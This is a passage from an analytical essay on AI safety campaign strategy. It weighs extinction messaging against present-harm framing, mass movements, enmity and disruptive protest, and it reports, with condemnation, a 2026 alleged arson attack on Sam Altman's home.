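A British trial gives this camp some support. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, reported how willing 3,467 adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58 and extinction 14. These scores are relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14% of readers would act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some action as well as opinion. The results fit those of Trippenbach and colleagues, who also found extinction the least compelling theme.

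Even if campaigns about present harms attract more people, those people may not support what existential risk campaigners want. For example, someone who signs a petition about AI's water use may not support a treaty on superintelligence.

### Do people who join over jobs or bills come to support limits on advanced AI?

One PauseAI organiser expected people recruited on other grounds to become concerned about AI risk, just as people who go vegan for the environment often come round to the moral case. The organiser gave up the idea after thinking it over for about a year. Recruiting people on other grounds had proved harder than expected. The administrators of a Facebook group of some 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI shared PauseAI's material, but nobody took it up. Campaigns about copyright also got little press attention.

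The organiser now thinks everything PauseAI does should put extinction at the centre. The group can still protest about a current issue, such as Google DeepMind breaking its safety commitments, if the speeches and placards explain how the issue relates to extinction.

This is one organisation's experience, and the organiser isn't sure why the approach failed. Artists who want payment for their work may have seen little use in a pause on training future models. Hardly anyone joined, so this case also provides no evidence about what happens after people join.

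The joint march in London went better. According to *One year of PauseAI UK*, it brought together the AI ethics and AI safety camps, which have a history of opposing each other. But marching together doesn't show that they adopted each other's goals.

Supporters of starting from present harms also point to Britain's Online Safety Act, which shows that a specific tragedy can lead to a broad law. After the teenager Molly Russell died, her father campaigned about the harmful content that Instagram's algorithm had shown her. The debate then widened to how companies design their platforms, and the eventual law went well beyond her case. But it still covered the same kind of company and similar harms, whereas a campaign about AI would have to take people from harm they can see to a danger that hasn't happened.

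Campaigners may not need to change anyone's mind if one measure suits everyone. PauseAI US makes this argument for a pause, which would slow job losses and deepfakes as well as the development of superintelligence. Few of the measures that won in 2026 have such broad effects. A company that can't build a data centre in an Ohio town may build it in Texas, and a law against sexual deepfakes doesn't limit how powerful the next model is. Allies who care about present harms are therefore most useful to existential risk campaigners when both demand restrictions on AI development itself.

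Campaign groups, such as PauseAI and those fighting data centres, could find out whether recruits change their minds. They could ask new members why they joined and which laws they support, then ask them again a year later, even if they have left.

### Should they avoid a mass movement?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht thinks a popular campaign would damage the cause whichever harms it started from. He wrote it in 2025, before most of the protests described earlier. His first argument is that useful demands change as quickly as the technology does. A movement formed to stop development at the level of GPT-4 would by now have an unworkable demand, but members often see changing a demand as betrayal. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could see how many people were still dying, whereas campaigners on extinction risk have no such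 count to measure progress by.

He also expects other causes to take over. A movement large enough to matter would need people who dislike technology companies, worry about the environment or fear for their jobs, and those concerns are easier to explain than catastrophic risk. Politicians could then satisfy the movement with laws that do little about that risk.

His third argument concerns authenticity. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht says they were responding to what looked like genuine opposition from ordinary voters. He thinks supporters of the ban could have dismissed that opposition as artificial if donors worried about existential risk had organised it. He prefers small organisations that really speak for a particular group, such as young people, artists or workers, and names the youth group Encode as a model.

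According to *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI accepts that a movement could drift or polarise, and has designed much of its structure and strategy to prevent this. It organises around a pause because a movement needs one clear demand, but it expects its supporters to be useful for any serious safety policy. McCoy replies to Leicht that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the groups that are organised when it does will shape the result.

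Events since then have partly supported Leicht. The biggest movement of 2026 was about data centres, and its victories did little to make advanced AI safer. But much of that movement grew out of local groups and would have existed whatever AI safety funders did, so a mass movement can form even if Leicht's allies follow his advice and stay out of it. The vote by 99 senators also supports his opponents, since it shows how much visible public opposition can achieve.

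### Should they avoid making enemies?

Condemnation might also be dangerous in itself. *Promoting enmity and bad vibes around AI safety* argues that telling two groups they are enemies makes them more likely to become enemies. Enemies stop looking for agreements that would benefit both sides, and if they have powerful AI, their enmity could end in catastrophe. The essay distinguishes enmity from conflict, because people in conflict can still look for a solution. Its main example is a social media post in which Yudkowsky told Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, that the heads of AI companies would discard him "like used toilet paper" if they could.

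Readers objected that a conflict can already be one-sided. If a company is endangering people who still regard it as a partner, warning them may lead to hostility but could also protect them. One reader thought nobody would believe a campaigner who said a company might kill everyone but wouldn't call it an enemy, an argument close to Miller's. Another worried about honesty, because a policymaker whose plan relies on Altman and Amodei cooperating needs to know that they are on bad terms, even if saying so makes relations worse.

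The best reply in that discussion was that campaigners can demand that someone stop without treating them as permanently bad. "You are risking my life and you must stop" leaves the listener a way out, whereas "You are the kind of person who does evil" may convince them that they have nothing to lose, or convince others that talking to them is pointless. The essay's causal chain is plausible but untested, and the essay concedes that the harm of a particular statement is hard to judge.

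### Does blame cut campaigners off from laboratory staff?

There is very little direct testimony on this. An alignment researcher at OpenAI, who works on making AI systems do what people intend, replied to Miller as one of the people he wanted to stigmatise. The researcher doubted that stigmatising them would work, and said that comparisons with Nazis, which others had made in the discussion, gave no reason to engage with the people making them. The researcher was still willing to talk to people with different views, so the objection was to one extreme kind of accusation rather than to criticism in general.

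That is one reply from someone with an obvious reason to dislike the tactic. Laboratory staff have also spoken out during years of public criticism of their employers, most visibly in July 2026, when more than 1,200 signed the statement. The criticism evidently didn't turn all staff against the campaigners' concerns, but nobody knows whether it encouraged the signers or made others refuse to sign.

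If stigma does make people leave, it may drive out the most conscientious first. Suppose a laboratory has 100 researchers, 20 of whom are very worried about safety. If half of those 20 resign and only a tenth of the other 80 do, the laboratory loses 18 people, and the very worried fall from 20% of the staff to about 12%. Miller might still count this as a success, since the laboratory would have fewer researchers and ten of those who left might become whistleblowers. Someone who thinks cautious employees prevent accidents would see the departures as a serious loss.

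PauseAI's approach varies. Elmore has criticised individual researchers, but PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* stresses how much the group has in common with its opponents, citing warnings from Altman, Amodei and Musk.

### Is the anger justified?

Whether anger is fair is a separate question from whether it is effective. Miller thinks outrage at the industry is both. He argues that outrage is an appropriate response if companies are imposing an enormous risk on everyone. People are usually entitled to be angry about a risk before it injures anyone. A driver who speeds past a school wrongs the children even if he hits no one, and a company that risks strangers' lives without asking them arguably wrongs them too.

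How much blame a person deserves depends on what they know and why they act. An executive who says publicly that AI might kill everyone, and builds it faster anyway, deserves more blame than a junior engineer who thinks the idea is science fiction. The engineer may be careless or mistaken. One of Miller's critics pointed out that wanting to kill people is very different from building something because one disagrees about how dangerous it is.

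Some employees have a better defence than ignorance. The OpenAI researcher took the job to reduce the risk, and Carlsmith acknowledged the danger while explaining his decision at length. This defence works only if the person reduces the risk by more than their work and reputation add to it by speeding the company up. Outsiders rarely know enough to judge that, which is a reason for campaigners to be slower to condemn individuals than companies.

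False accusations also harm the people accused. For this reason, a commenter who supports protests against the laboratories was wary of calling people evil. Anyone who calls a person evil is telling others to shun them and take away their power, and owes them more than an apology if the accusation is wrong. Campaigners don't need the same caution when they say that a named company broke a promise, provided it did, because they can check the claim and the company can respond to it.

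### What anger could cost

Party polarisation is probably the biggest political risk of anger. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become a partisan issue in the United States and that AI campaigners must avoid this "at all costs". Anger at AI companies needn't be partisan, because voters in both parties distrust them. But Democrats used data centres as an issue against Republicans in 2026, and angry people may be more likely to rely on party loyalty. Some Republicans who worry about AI may stop supporting AI safety if they come to see it as a Democratic attack on their party. A cause supported by only one party would have little chance of winning 60 votes in the Senate.

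Anger could also produce demands that miss the main danger. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be overwhelmed by passionate people who misunderstand the problem. He gave the water use of data centres as an example of an issue the two sides can't agree on. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab thinks experts underestimate how well the public can understand complicated subjects.

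Both could be right, since people can understand a complicated issue and still settle for a satisfying punishment. Suppose a chatbot harms a child and furious voters demand action. A legislator could respond with a large fine for the company, which might be fair and might protect other children. But if voters then lose interest, the company can go on training more powerful systems without outside tests. A campaign that wants those tests has to ask for them specifically while people are still angry.

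### Threats and violence

In 2025, OpenAI's San Francisco offices went into lockdown because of a threat. According to Transformer, an activist said to be a senior member of Stop AI had purportedly made it. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning all violence. Transformer's account, written within days while details were still emerging, doesn't establish who made the threat or why.

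A more serious attack followed in 2026. At about 4 a.m. on 10 April, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an exterior gate alight. The Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) names the suspect as Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Spring, Texas. Prosecutors allege he travelled to California to kill the head of an AI company. According to a Department of Justice affidavit, he threw the device at two neighbouring houses with the same owner, then tried to set fire to the company's headquarters.

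Moreno-Gama had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", according to court documents described by Fortune (2026). Prosecutors say he told security guards at OpenAI that he wanted to burn the building down and kill everyone inside. They also say he was carrying a list of AI executives' names and addresses.

On 5 May he pleaded not guilty in a state court to attempted murder and attempted arson (Newsday, 2026). The state charges carry sentences of 19 years to life, and he also faces federal charges. His lawyers called the incident "a property crime, at best" (The Next Web, 2026). At a hearing in July, his public defender said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the incident (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August.

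These are allegations, and the motive is not settled. The suspect's writings suggest he feared extinction, but they don't show that a campaign's message caused the attack. His lawyer's account of his mental state offers a different explanation. He reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on PauseAI's Discord server, an online chat forum. The server is public, so his posts don't show that PauseAI encouraged him. The group said it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment".

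Within 48 hours of the attack, police arrested two other people for allegedly shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

Altman responded that much criticism of AI came from sincere concern and that he welcomed debate, but he asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics", according to Local News Matters. His company would benefit from gentler criticism, but he also had good reason to ask for calm after his home was attacked.

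Warnings of extinction could contribute to violence without appealing to anger. Someone who is certain a company will kill everyone might decide burning down its offices is the lesser evil. But anger seems to have shaped some of the response to the attack. Transformer found Reddit and Instagram users joking about it and asking where to contribute to the suspect's bail, while people in AI safety condemned the attack. Transformer compares the jokes to the admiration for Luigi Mangione after the killing of a health insurance executive in 2024.

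Transformer also argues that climate activists have spoken of existential stakes for decades without provoking comparable attacks on oil executives, and that organised politics gives angry people something better to do. The comparison is reassuring but inconclusive, because such attacks are so rare that nobody can measure whether a particular kind of message makes them more or less likely.

Campaigners can still control their own words. According to Transformer, the Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as its director of public engagement but parted with him a little over two weeks later, when podcast clips emerged in which he said people should respond to the AI race by burning down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the companies down, but listeners couldn't have been expected to know that.

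### Does disruptive protest help or hurt?

Most confrontational protest isn't violent. Stop AI's members chained OpenAI's door, and Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices because he thought a company could easily ignore a one-day protest. Researchers have studied how the public reacts to such tactics in other movements.

Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff ran six experiments for *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020) on movements that included animal rights, opposition to abortion and opposition to Donald Trump. Participants learned about protesters who used either moderate tactics or more extreme ones, such as blocking a highway or vandalising property. In all six experiments, people supported the movement less when its tactics were extreme, and in five they also supported its cause less. They tended to see the extreme tactics as immoral,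 felt less connected to the protesters and identified with them less. The effect was largely the same whatever people already thought about the issue. The dilemma is that extreme tactics can also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) then studied movements with more than one group. In two online experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change, participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement. The description of the moderate group was always the same, but people supported the moderates more when the other group used radical tactics, because they seemed more reasonable by contrast. Radical demands without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

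The two papers' findings are compatible because they concern support for different groups. Blocking a road may make people dislike the protesters but increase support for a more moderate group with similar aims. Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation, may be an example. The public disliked its tactics, and the group said it had failed. But Social Change Lab credits the protests with making insulation a much more prominent issue, which more moderate groups then used to win policy changes.

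If AI campaigns work the same way, Stop AI could lose support by blocking doors while PauseAI gains some. That depends on whether people can tell the two groups apart. The experiments described two clearly distinct groups, whereas a voter who hears about Stop AI, Stop The AI Race and PauseAI may assume they are one organisation. Leicht makes a similar point and adds that shared funders would make it harder for moderate groups to distance themselves from radical ones. Moderate groups would help people see the difference by condemning illegal tactics quickly and publicly.

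Neither paper is about AI, and both record people's immediate reactions, not what happens after months of protest. The radical tactics in the 2022 experiments included violence, but the result is not an argument for it, because the experiments measured only what readers thought of the moderates, not the harm to victims. Evidence from real elections also suggests that violence can reduce political support. Omar Wasow (2020) found that white voters in counties near non-violent civil rights protests in the 1960s moved towards the Democrats, while those near violent protests moved away from them.

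### What to say to the public, legislators and laboratory staff

The table shows what each position would mean in practice. Some entries apply an argument to an audience that its supporters have said little about.

| Position | General public | Legislators | Laboratory employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the danger plainly | Say that AI could kill everyone, and explain why | Ask for limits that match the danger | Encourage them to say in public what they believe in private |
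| Condemn the builders | Name the people and companies taking the risk | Condemn lobbying for the industry | Shame them into leaving, then welcome whistleblowers |
| Start from present harms | Talk first about jobs, children and data centres | Bring along the voters and workers whom AI is hurting | Treat them as workers with power over their employers |
| Avoid a mass movement | Support small groups that speak for a real constituency | Offer expert advice that changes with the technology | Keep working with them as experts |
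| Avoid enmity | Criticise decisions without stirring up hatred | Don't tell officials that companies want to destroy them | Keep talking, and leave them a way to change course |

Plain warnings of extinction seem to suit legislators better than the public, because legislators can respond by introducing a bill, while voters usually have no way to act. ControlAI, a campaign group, has used such warnings to persuade more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties to back AI safety measures publicly. Its campaign had no comparison group, so a different message might have worked as well. PauseAI's volunteers are trying something similar in the United States. According to *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, they ask members of Congress to speak publicly about extinction, support a treaty with China and back a bill called the AI Risk Evaluation Act.

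Starting from present harms looks more promising for attracting the general public, but campaigners who do so need to say early on that they also want limits on advanced AI. Otherwise their new allies may feel misled, with good reason. Calling people evil looks riskiest with AI lab employees, because campaigners want them to sign statements, report dangers and resign, all of which depend on their being willing to listen.

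A campaign can't keep these messages separate. Researchers at OpenAI read the posts that describe them as evil, and a congressional aide who hears only about deepfakes in a meeting can later look up the group's predictions of extinction. A group should therefore be prepared to defend what it tells one audience to all the others.
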